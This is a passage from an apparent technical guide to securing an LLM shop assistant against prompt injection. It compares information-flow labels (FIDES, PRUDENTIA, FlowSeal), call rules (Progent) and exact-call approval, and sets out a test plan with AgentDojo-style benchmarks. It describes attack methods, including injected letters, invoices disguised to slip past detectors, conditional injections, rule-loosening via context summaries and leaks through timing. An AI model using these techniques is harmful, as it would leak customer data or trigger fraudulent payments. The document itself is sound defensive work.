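Each piece of data has two labels. The first marks it as trusted if only the shop could have written it, and untrusted otherwise. The second lists the people who may read it. When the software combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result, as in CaMeL. The result is trusted only if both pieces are.

Suppose the customer with the cracked lid copies a repair firm on his message to the shop. The assistant looks up his order and drafts a reply.

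| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | untrusted | customer, repair firm, staff |
| Order 4127, without the name field | trusted | customer, staff |
| Draft reply made from both | untrusted | customer, staff |

The repair firm may read the letter but not the order, so it may not read the draft. Combining data can only make a label stricter, so adding trusted data to the letter never makes the result trusted or allows anyone new to read it.

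A language model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its context, so a reply that only thanks the customer for writing gets the same label as one that quotes his order.

### The check at each sink

Two checks cover most tool calls. For an action with consequences, such as a refund, code checks that the decision to act and the important arguments are trusted. For a message, it checks that every recipient is allowed to read the content.

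| Call | Label that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | He may read both the letter and the order | passes |
| Reply to everyone on the letter | The repair firm may not read the order | fails |
| Reply to an address the letter asks for | The stranger may read neither | fails |
| Refund of an amount stated in the letter | The amount is untrusted | held for an employee |
| Refund of the price in the order record, after the model has read the letter | The amount is trusted but the decision is not | held for an employee |

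With the reader check alone, an injection can still change what the reply says, but not who receives the order data. The trust check alone would let an employee have Ana's order data sent to a courier who isn't on the list of readers. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a message if it passes either check, on the grounds that a disclosure is intentional if someone trusted decided on it. Requiring both checks is safer, but the shop would have to add the courier to the list first.

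### How FIDES hides data from the planner

The simplest agent with labels puts everything it reads into one context. After the first letter, that context is untrusted, and the code holds every refund for the rest of the session. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how Microsoft's FIDES delays this as long as possible. If an employee asked it to deal with the latest letter, it would work as follows:

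1. The context starts with the employee's request and the shop's instructions, which count as trusted.
2. The planning model asks for the letter. The mail tool returns it in separate fields, each with its own label. The time of arrival is trusted, while the subject and the text are not.
3. Code compares each field's label with the label of the context. It shows the model the time, stores the subject and the text in variables, and shows only the variables' names.
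4. The model can use a variable as an argument in a tool call. Just before the call, code replaces the name with the content and checks the labels. The decision to call can therefore be trusted even if an argument isn't.
5. If the model needs something from the letter, it can put a question to a quarantined model. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label.
6. If that isn't enough, the planning model can inspect a variable. It then sees the content, and the context takes on the variable's label.

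In Willison's dual-model pattern, the planning model may see at most a choice from a fixed list. FIDES lets the planning model read the whole letter, but the model then can't take actions that are forbidden in an untrusted context.

Labels in FIDES can also record how much information an answer could contain. A yes or no ranks lowest, then a choice from a list, then free text. The shop could let an untrusted "yes" to "Does this letter report an injury?" alert the safety manager, because little harm follows if the sender lied, but it should not let an untrusted "yes" trigger a refund.

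### What FIDES stopped, and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one fixed type of attack. They corrected the count of successful injections by hand where the benchmark had misjudged a case. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
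| Basic, no checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks stopped the attacks in both designs, so the reason to hide data is to complete more tasks with the checks on. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50% of tasks under the checks, averaged over the four applications, and the basic agent completed 42%. The undefended agent completed 84%, so the checks greatly reduced task completion. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 points.

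Many of the failures were by design. In 44% of the banking tasks, the next step depends on data the agent reads, such as a file of payment instructions, so the checks block the payment. Only 5% of the office tasks are like this. The shop's complaints resemble the banking tasks, so the shop should expect the checks to hold many refunds.

The zeros also need careful interpretation. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so their labels matched the attacks exactly. A shop has to label its fields before it knows where attacks will come from. They also didn't count attacks that changed the agent's text without changing its actions or leaking anything, so they wouldn't have counted a false approval in the staff summary.

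### Progent: rules for calls instead of labels for data

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the data unlabelled and restrict the tool calls. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For the kettle complaint, the rules might be, in simplified form:

```
allow get_order  if number = 4127
allow send_mail  if to = the sender's address
allow refund     if order = 4127 and amount ≤ 30
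```

Code checks every call against the list and blocks any that matches no rule. The agent gets an error message and can continue with the rest of its task.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Because that model may read hostile text, Progent checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic. The solver compares the new rules with the old ones. If the new rules allow no additional calls, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. A letter might lead the model to propose allowing refunds for order 3980 as well, but the solver would detect the extra permission.

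Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, where only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB, another benchmark. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent does not stop attacks on the agent's text, and that its guarantee depends on the quality of the rules. The paper also warns that hostile tool results may loosen the rules during an update. The solver prevents this unless the owner has turned on automatic approval for every expansion.

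The rules above allow any text in an email to the sender, including Ana Ruiz's order if it is in the context. Labels would prevent this, but labels alone would not stop a refund that is based entirely on trusted data and is still far too large.

Progent is the better choice when the owner can define safe calls by their arguments, such as a refund limited to one order and €30. It is also easier to add to an existing agent, because it sits between the agent and its tools. FIDES is better when a call's safety depends on whose data it contains, as it does for nearly every reply the shop sends. The kettle shop should use both, with reader labels on replies and fixed rules on refunds. Programmers should write the refund rules themselves, because the limit doesn't depend on the letter.

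### Private data can leak without an injection

Someone can get private data out of an assistant by giving it an ordinary-looking job. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested three ways of doing this. A shop might meet them in these forms:

- An outsider shares a page about a delivery problem and asks the assistant to fill in its part. It writes down Ana's order details as a contribution to joint work.
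- The page lists five possible addresses for Ana, and the outsider asks the assistant to delete the wrong ones. The assistant writes nothing private, but the address it leaves is hers.
- A mail asks the assistant to reply only "completed", while a separate page asks for the details. The mail conversation looks harmless.

The researchers tried these attacks on an assistant whose prompt required it to get the owner's consent whenever someone requested information. The prompt had kept leaks to between 1.9% and 3.0% of private items under earlier attacks. Under these attacks, 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% leaked, because the model often failed to recognise a request for information and so did not seek consent.

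Their own system, FlowSeal, stores each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it. Code tracks which records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. It delivers the content to approved recipients and withholds it from blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate language model, given only the private records and the proposed text, answers "safe" or "blocked". Leaks fell to 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences, and took 37% longer than an undefended agent.

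When the researchers replaced the separate model with code that blocked every unknown recipient, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When the code allowed every recipient, 24.9% of the items leaked under the shared-page attack. FlowSeal's confidentiality proof therefore assumes that the model makes no mistakes. The model reads text that an outsider may have influenced, but Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their study, so their figures don't apply to the shop's hostile letters.

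FlowSeal also blocked appropriate disclosures. When owners would have consented if asked, the agent shared the requested items in 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61% or more with the prompt-based defences. This was mostly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal.

Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model, but Costa and colleagues describe ordinary code making the check before each call. A strict reader check would also stop the assistant from deleting addresses on the shared page, if the shop treats the page as a sink and everyone with access to it as a recipient. The check is less of a burden if each letter has its own context containing only the sender's orders, because the assistant then seldom holds anything the recipient isn't allowed to read.

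### When everything becomes untrusted

Strict labels can stop an agent from completing its tasks. With the checks on, the basic agent's results on Slack tasks fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Hiding data in variables recovers some of the loss, but it adds model calls, and GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables' names. Another proposal is to find the parts of the context that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those parts alone, so that it needs only their labels. This also takes extra computation.

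Kolluri and colleagues instead tell the planning model about the labels and rules. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and must give a justification before it opens a variable. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If a mail lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the mail once instead of approving ten actions. But endorsing the mail changes the label of all its contents, including any passage the user overlooked. If an employee endorsed the kettle complaint after reading only the visible text, the hidden passage would also become trusted, and the trust check would no longer block actions based on it. The shop should let staff endorse only single values, such as an order number.

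### What the choice of branch gives away

Labels follow data, but information can also leak through what the agent decides to do. Suppose the assistant sends a stranger the shop's returns leaflet only if Ana's four-digit postcode is above 5000. The leaflet is public, so it passes the reader check, but the stranger learns whether the postcode is above 5000 by seeing whether the leaflet arrives. Fourteen yes-or-no answers like this are enough to find the postcode, since 2^14 is more than 10,000.

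FIDES doesn't prevent this. Its guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers the content that tools send out but not what an attacker can infer from which tools the agent called. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference, a stricter property that would stop the shop from answering a letter after looking up an order.

An easier remedy is to make the visible steps the same in every branch. The assistant could send exactly one reply to each letter, at a fixed time, whatever it finds in the database. Customers would then wait longer for simple answers.

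### Missing labels and wrong ones

Someone might add a courier's tracking tool and forget to label its results. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Nobody would notice the mistake in ordinary use, because the assistant would keep working. The safer default is "untrusted, readable only by staff". The missing label would then hold up refunds and block replies until someone added it, which would be annoying but would make the mistake noticeable.

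A label can also cover too much. In FIDES, one label can apply to a whole record and everything in it. If a programmer marks the order record as trusted, the name field becomes trusted too, unless it has its own label.

When an employee pastes a customer's letter into a request, the letter gains the employee's authority. The shop can reduce this risk by letting staff attach letters from the mailbox, so that the code can preserve each letter's origin label, and by treating pasted text as untrusted until the employee confirms it. Staff then need an extra click to confirm even their own notes, and a hurried employee may still confirm a hostile letter.

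The software can make the same mistake even when nobody pastes anything. When a conversation gets too long, many agents have a model summarise the earlier part. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,108 automatic summaries recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, all of which the software inserted as messages from the user. In the shop, a refund that the code blocked in the morning might appear in the afternoon as unfinished work that the staff requested.

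Fei and colleagues tested how this affects Progent. They had it write new rules for every request because the agent completed 68% of later tasks that way, but only 12% with rules fixed at the first request. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and a planted notice gave a different one. After a summary, the new rules allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another. When the models wrote the rules from the user's own words, the rules never allowed that payment.

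A better summary wouldn't solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the rules allow payment to an account from a genuine notice, and q the probability for a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that for any system that sees only the text and not who wrote it,

```
p − q ≤ d
```

where d measures how well anyone could distinguish genuine notices from forged ones, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always. If the forgery looks exactly like the real thing, d is 0, and the system has to accept both equally often.

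As a remedy, they give each of the user's messages a cryptographic code when it arrives and keep an exact copy. The agent still reads the summary, but the model that writes the rules gets only the complete list of authenticated messages. In 40 attacked runs, no attacker achieved their goal. If a message is missing or altered, the software blocks all calls, so an attacker who can tamper with the stored copies can stop the work. Anything the user pastes also gets a valid code, so the shop still needs the separate treatment for pasted text.

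### Approve the exact call

Held actions go to a person for approval, and it matters what that person approves. Dongol compares two versions of a mail agent that needs its user's approval for every message. In both, the agent reads an email, the user approves a reply, and the agent sends it.

In the version called Tool Approval, each approval permits the next use of the mail tool, whatever the message contains. A user approves a reply, but before the agent sends it, the model follows an instruction in a hostile email to send private data. The monitor lets the data out because there is a valid approval. This uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks the reply that the user wanted to send. In the shop, an employee's approval of an apology for a cracked lid could let the agent send other customers' orders to a stranger.

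Call Approval permits a message only if its arguments exactly match the approved ones. If the model tries to send something else, the monitor blocks it and the approved reply still goes out. The shop's code should therefore store the recipient, full text and any attachments when the employee approves them, and compare them with the call immediately before sending. For a refund, it should store the order, amount and card. If any of these details change, the action needs a new approval.

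A small leak remains when the private data is identical to the approved reply. The injected call then passes and the message leaves one step early, so an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns that the two match. This hardly matters if the reply is a long apology, but it could if the reply is a single word and the secret is a yes or no. Sending replies at fixed times would close this leak too.

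### Approvals that nobody reads

Exact approval protects the shop only if the employee reads what is on the screen. Kolluri and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many security prompts start to approve them without thinking. In their own experiments, they count the prompts but assume the person always decides correctly, and their finding that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends on this assumption.

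If the assistant answers 500 letters a day and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each reply, the approvals take more than four hours. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action required about 48 approvals in the tasks it completed. With label checks, only calls that failed a check needed approval, and the number fell to 32. FIDES needed about 19, and PRUDENTIA needed fewer still. At best, PRUDENTIA needed 2.9 times fewer approvals than an agent with no labels. At that ratio, the shop's employee would still get about 170 prompts a day. Attackers can cause more prompts by sending more letters that trigger them, so the shop should limit how many one sender can cause.

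PRUDENTIA needed no approvals for browser tasks such as posting a comment, because the agent could do them without reading what strangers had written. Delivery questions can work much the same way. The shop should reserve employee review for refunds and unusual replies, where the decision depends on what the letter says.

An attacker may also influence the prompt itself. If the assistant explains why it wants to pay a refund, a hostile letter can supply the explanation, for instance that a manager has already agreed. In PRUDENTIA, code decides when to ask, so an attacker can't suppress the question, but Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the screen to future work. They suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, which an attacker can't alter. For the kettle, code could build the prompt from the actual call:

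```
PAY       €30.00 to the card used for order 4127
AMOUNT    from the order record (trusted)
REASON    from the customer's letter (untrusted):
          "The lid arrived cracked."
APPROVALS none in the shop's records
```

The model writes none of this. The last line comes from a database query, so a manager's approval that was made up in a letter can't appear there. The employee still has to decide whether to believe that the lid is cracked. They could ask for a photograph, but a dishonest customer can fake one.

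## Test whether the separation holds

The shop now has a design for its assistant. Before strangers can write to the assistant, someone has to check that the running system matches the design. The tester must establish four things:

- Untrusted text has no path that the diagram lacks.
- Every check runs every time, and nothing gets around it.
- Attacks fail even if the attacker knows how the system works.
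- The assistant still does its work.

Published benchmarks address only the last two, and many use attacks written before the defence existed. For the first two, the shop has to test its own system.

### Look for missing paths and skipped checks

To find paths missing from the diagram, the tester can put a different random string into each source, run a day's mail through a copy of the system, and search for the strings in everything the system has written, including logs, caches and outgoing requests. If a string turns up somewhere the diagram doesn't connect to its source, the diagram is missing a path. Finding no such string is only weak evidence that the diagram is complete, because a model may reword a letter and drop the string. The tester should also repeat the two-container test for shared services.

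Narisetty and colleagues judge checks on tool calls by three requirements that J. P. Anderson set out in 1972 for a "reference monitor". The system must always invoke the monitor, and the monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. An easy test of the first requirement is to set every check to deny everything and give the assistant a normal day's work. Any refund, mail or web request that still goes out has bypassed the checks. To test the second, the tester should try to change the rules using the assistant's own credentials. The tester can also stop the checking program in the middle of a task, which should make the assistant stop too.

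### Replace the model with one that always obeys

When an attack on the complete system fails, the code may have stopped it, or the model may just not have followed the attacker's instructions that time. To test the code alone, the shop can replace the model with a short program that follows every instruction it receives. This test is an inference from the rule that a designer should assume the attacker chooses the model's output, and doesn't come from a published protocol.

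1. The tester defines a simple notation for commands that only the stand-in understands, such as a tool's name followed by its arguments.
2. The tester puts a command into one source, for example a refund of €3,000 in the name field.
3. The stand-in reads whatever the software passes to the model and outputs the command as a tool call, a reply or a field value.
4. The tester checks what took effect in a test bank account, the outgoing mail, the log of a test web server and the staff's screen.
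5. The tester repeats this for every source and every sink.

If a quarantined model may return only the 48 fixed messages, its stand-in returns each of them in turn, then some that break the format. This covers every message that can cross the separation, so the result needs no statistics. A stand-in also replaces the planning model and should never receive a command. If it does, untrusted text has reached the planning model, and the test has failed even if a later check blocks the call.

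A design that relies on structure should pass, but one that relies on a detector or the model's training will probably fail, because the stand-in obeys anything the detector misses. These protections may still be useful, but the shop can only estimate how often they work.

The stand-in tests only the commands the tester thought of. It doesn't write plans as a real planning model does, so it won't reveal a plan in which a letter's contents determine which tools are used. To find such plans, the tester should collect a few hundred plans from the real planning model and run them with the stand-in in place of the quarantined model. The stand-in also can't show whether customers get useful answers.

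### What AgentDojo measures

The tester also needs attacks on the real model, and most research uses *AgentDojo* (2024) for these. The original version has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code inspects the simulated environment after each run to see, for example, whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the outcome. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent can't carry it out even then, a failed injection doesn't show whether the defence works.

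The three usual measures, which He and colleagues describe, are the attack success rate, the share of users' tasks completed under attack, and the share completed without an attack. A tester needs all three, because a defence can stop attacks by abandoning the user's task.

The usual attack is a fixed template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user. *AgentDojo* describes its own attacks as "relatively simple". Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AgentDyn* that many newer models have seen this template in training. A low score may therefore mean only that the model or the filter recognises the template.

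Li and colleagues also object to where some of the attacks appear. In one case, the attacker's text is in the main text of an honest person's website, where a stranger couldn't normally write. The shop should test only places that strangers can reach. It should test all of them, because Fu and colleagues found that text that usually fails by one route can succeed by another.

### Let the attack adapt

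*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns AgentDojo into a test with an adaptive attacker. A language model writes an injection, receives a count of how many times it worked, and uses the results so far to write the next one. It makes only six attempts for each goal and location. It has information about the general kinds of defence but not about which one is in use, and each injection has to work whatever users ask for.

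The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter (a model that removes injections) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (a plan, with a model that judges changes) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
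| Progent (rules for calls) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL (labels and policies) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In one test of the PIGuard detector, a user asked the agent to pay a bill from a file. The fixed attack added a message addressed to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed most of it. The adaptive attack made the file look like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account number. No sentence looked like an instruction to an AI, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid.

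CaMeL and Progent probably resisted the attacks better because they don't have to recognise hostile text. But CaMeL's attack success rate wasn't zero with every model. With GPT-5.4-mini, both kinds of attack succeeded in 1.8% of cases, all of them travel tasks. For Progent and DRIFT, Ma and colleagues ran the search against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, so an attacker who searched against the real system might do better.

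The adaptive attack sometimes scored lower than the fixed one because the rules required it to return a new text. A real attacker can use whichever works, so a tester should count the more successful of the two for each case. More information didn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues showed the attacking model PIGuard's scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it focused on getting past the detector and wrote texts that were less persuasive to the agent. The shop should therefore run the search both with and without a description of its defences.

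### One independent test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a test of Progent using an attack on its weakest part, the language model that updates the rules. The attack disguises a harmful action as a necessary step that someone has already authorised, so that this model will allow it. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote the rules. The researchers took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every attacker goal, and ran each pair three times.

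| Application | Undefended, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent stopped most of the attacks, and the adaptive attack did no better on average. But the average success rates of the two attacks against Progent work out to only 17 and 13 successes, each in 336 trials across banking and Slack. The three runs repeated the same 112 cases with the agent's randomness set to zero, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it holds for other cases.

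The office result isn't evidence that Progent works, because attacks there failed even without it. Narisetty and colleagues read the records to rule out a fault in the test. In the case they describe, the agent had received the hostile text and ignored it. Testers should always include a run without the defence.

The attack was also weak. Narisetty and colleagues wrote it by hand and think its polite disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try an attack that uses only calls the rules permit. They work for a security company that builds its tools on this type of defence, and they describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

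Ma and colleagues found a similar result in a broader test on five models. Their adaptive attack succeeded against Progent more often than the fixed attack on three of the models, but its success rate on those three never exceeded 4.6%. Tests by two independent teams therefore support Progent, though neither team tried the strongest possible attack.

### Forty cases that revealed a gap

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) kept AgentDojo's office setting but changed the attackers' goals. The researchers paired each of the 40 user tasks with one randomly chosen attack and tested GPT-5.6-Luna. None of the attacks succeeded, even without a defence.

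The researchers then had another model rewrite each case so that the injection took effect only under a stated condition, concerned the same subject as the user's task, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. For example, an injection in an invoice might make the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. Seven of the 40 new attacks (17.5%) succeeded against the undefended model.

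| Defence | New attacks that succeeded | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 27.5% |
| PromptArmor (a model that removes injections) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 90% |
| DeBERTa (detector) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 40% |
| MELON (comparison of two runs) | 8 of 40 (20%) | not stated |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate but completed only 11 of the 40 tasks. Forty cases are too few to show which defence is safest. One successful attack in 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 13%, and MELON and no defence differ by a single case. The experiment does show that a model can pass all the selected cases from a well-known benchmark and still fail on modest variations of them.

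Chang and colleagues describe attacks by nine properties, each with two possible values. They found that nine benchmarks together miss 19 of the 144 possible pairs of values from different properties. Some values, such as hidden text or an attack split between two documents, take extra work to build into a test. The benchmarks miss 15 of the 36 pairs in which both values are of this kind.

The shop can use the same properties to vary its own tests. One letter could contain a passage that takes effect only when someone asks for a refund. Another could contain half of an attack and link to a page with the other half. A third could contain text meant to plant an instruction in the saved reason for a refund, to influence a later conversation.

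### Test whether the assistant can still do its work

According to Li and colleagues, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it reads. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completes none of those six.

Li and colleagues' benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. Every task requires new decisions along the way and contains at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. A defence that ignores every outside instruction therefore fails. Tasks take an average of 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo.

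Without attacks, undefended GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. With Progent it completed 7%, because Progent's rules gradually blocked tools that the agent needed later. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. This may be partly due to missing preparation. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each application, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn test. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but that is no evidence of security, since an agent that completes nothing gives an attacker little to hijack.

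An agent can still do useful work on these tasks when a defence checks where its data comes from. ROPE, which Ma developed with several of the same colleagues, blocks a call when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted content. On AgentDyn, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence, and 2.9% of adaptive attacks succeeded against ROPE. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, task completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%. These figures come from ROPE's developers.

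Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its tasks without asking the user for confirmation. The kettle shop, however, wants some letters to reach an employee, so it should count the letters answered correctly, answered wrongly, and passed to an employee. The last count matters because an assistant that passes on every letter is safe but saves the staff no work.

### What zero successes can show

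Suppose a tester makes n independent attacks and all of them fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance is just 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

| Independent attacks, all failed | Upper 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
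| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The row for 129 applies to Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with auto mode, which made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. These don't count as 1,290 independent trials, because attempts on the same scenario face the same weaknesses. The last row gives the one-in-a-million rate calculated earlier for 10,000 hostile mails. Confirming that rate would take three million tests, more than any shop can run.

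The formula also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The fixed attack failed against PIGuard in all 389 cases, which would give a bound of 0.8% for that attack alone. The adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of the same cases.

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each result influences the next attempt. When a wording partly works, the attacker improves it, so the success rate rises during the test. The tester should therefore report the result of a search as "no success in 100 attempts for this goal", together with what the attacker knew. A success rate would suggest more certainty than the test can provide.

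### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every possible input, including attacks no tester has thought of, which no number of failed attacks can do. The fence theorem, for example, holds whichever text the model obeys.

But a proof's assumptions may be wrong in the shop, so the tester should turn each one into a test. If the proof assumes that every call passes the monitor, the deny-everything test checks that. If the proof assumes that the labels are correct, the tester can store a command in each field that strangers can write to and see whether the software marks the command as untrusted.

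### A test plan for the shop

The shop needs a separate copy of the system with invented customers, a fake payment service and a web server that the testers control. With the saved refund reasons as a fifth source, there are 20 paths to test.

The tester first runs the deny-everything test, then runs the stand-in with at least ten different commands on each path, or 200 cases in all, plus the 48 fixed messages. Next, the tester runs adaptive attacks against the real model on every path that the design leaves open. A hundred attempts for each goal is a reasonable minimum, since most of the successful searches by Nasr and colleagues needed fewer. The attacker should know the shop's design and rules, and should also try forging sender addresses, writing text to persuade the employee who approves refunds, and inferring private facts from the timing of replies.

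| Sink | Cases to include from each source | What to measure | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Another customer's order, an added web address, a changed recipient | The complete outgoing message | Any private data that the recipient may not read, or any address that code didn't insert |
| Refund | A wrong order, an excessive amount, another card, a second refund, a change after approval | Payments in the fake payment service | Any payment outside the limits or different from what the employee approved |
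| Fetched link | An unapproved server, private data in the address, an approved server that forwards requests | Requests that arrive at the test server | Any request that carries private data or reaches an unapproved server |
| Staff summary | A false approval, a forged heading, an image, a missing report of a burn | The screen, and what employees do after reading it | A customer's claim shown as the shop's record, a loaded image, or a lost injury report |

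Each test should continue into a second session, because the first may have stored something. A single failure with the stand-in means the design or the code needs repair. With the real model, the same standard applies to leaks and to payments outside the limits. For harms within the limits, such as an undeserved €30 refund, the owner can set an acceptable rate. To support a rate of 1%, about 300 varied attacks must all fail, and the result applies only to similar attacks.

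Finally, the assistant should handle a week of ordinary mail, including letters with legitimate instructions such as a new delivery address. The owner should decide in advance how many letters the assistant must answer correctly and how many it can leave to staff. Every letter about an injury must reach a person. The tester then reruns part of the week's mail with hostile letters mixed in, because an attack in one letter may affect the answers to others.

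| Change to the system | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, server, permission or source of text | Redraw the diagram and repeat the whole plan |
| A new category or field in the fixed format | Every message it makes possible, with the stand-in, and then the ordinary mail |
| Changed labels, rules, approval screen or display code | The deny-everything test, all stand-in cases and the ordinary mail |
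| A new model or changed instructions | The adaptive attacks and the ordinary mail |
| A change in how the assistant stores or summarises conversations | All cases that continue into a second session |
| A newly published attack on a similar product | The same route in the shop's system, followed by a new adaptive search |

The stand-in results still hold for a new model as long as the code around the model stays the same. The stand-in cases take little compute because they use no language model, so the shop can run them automatically before every software update.
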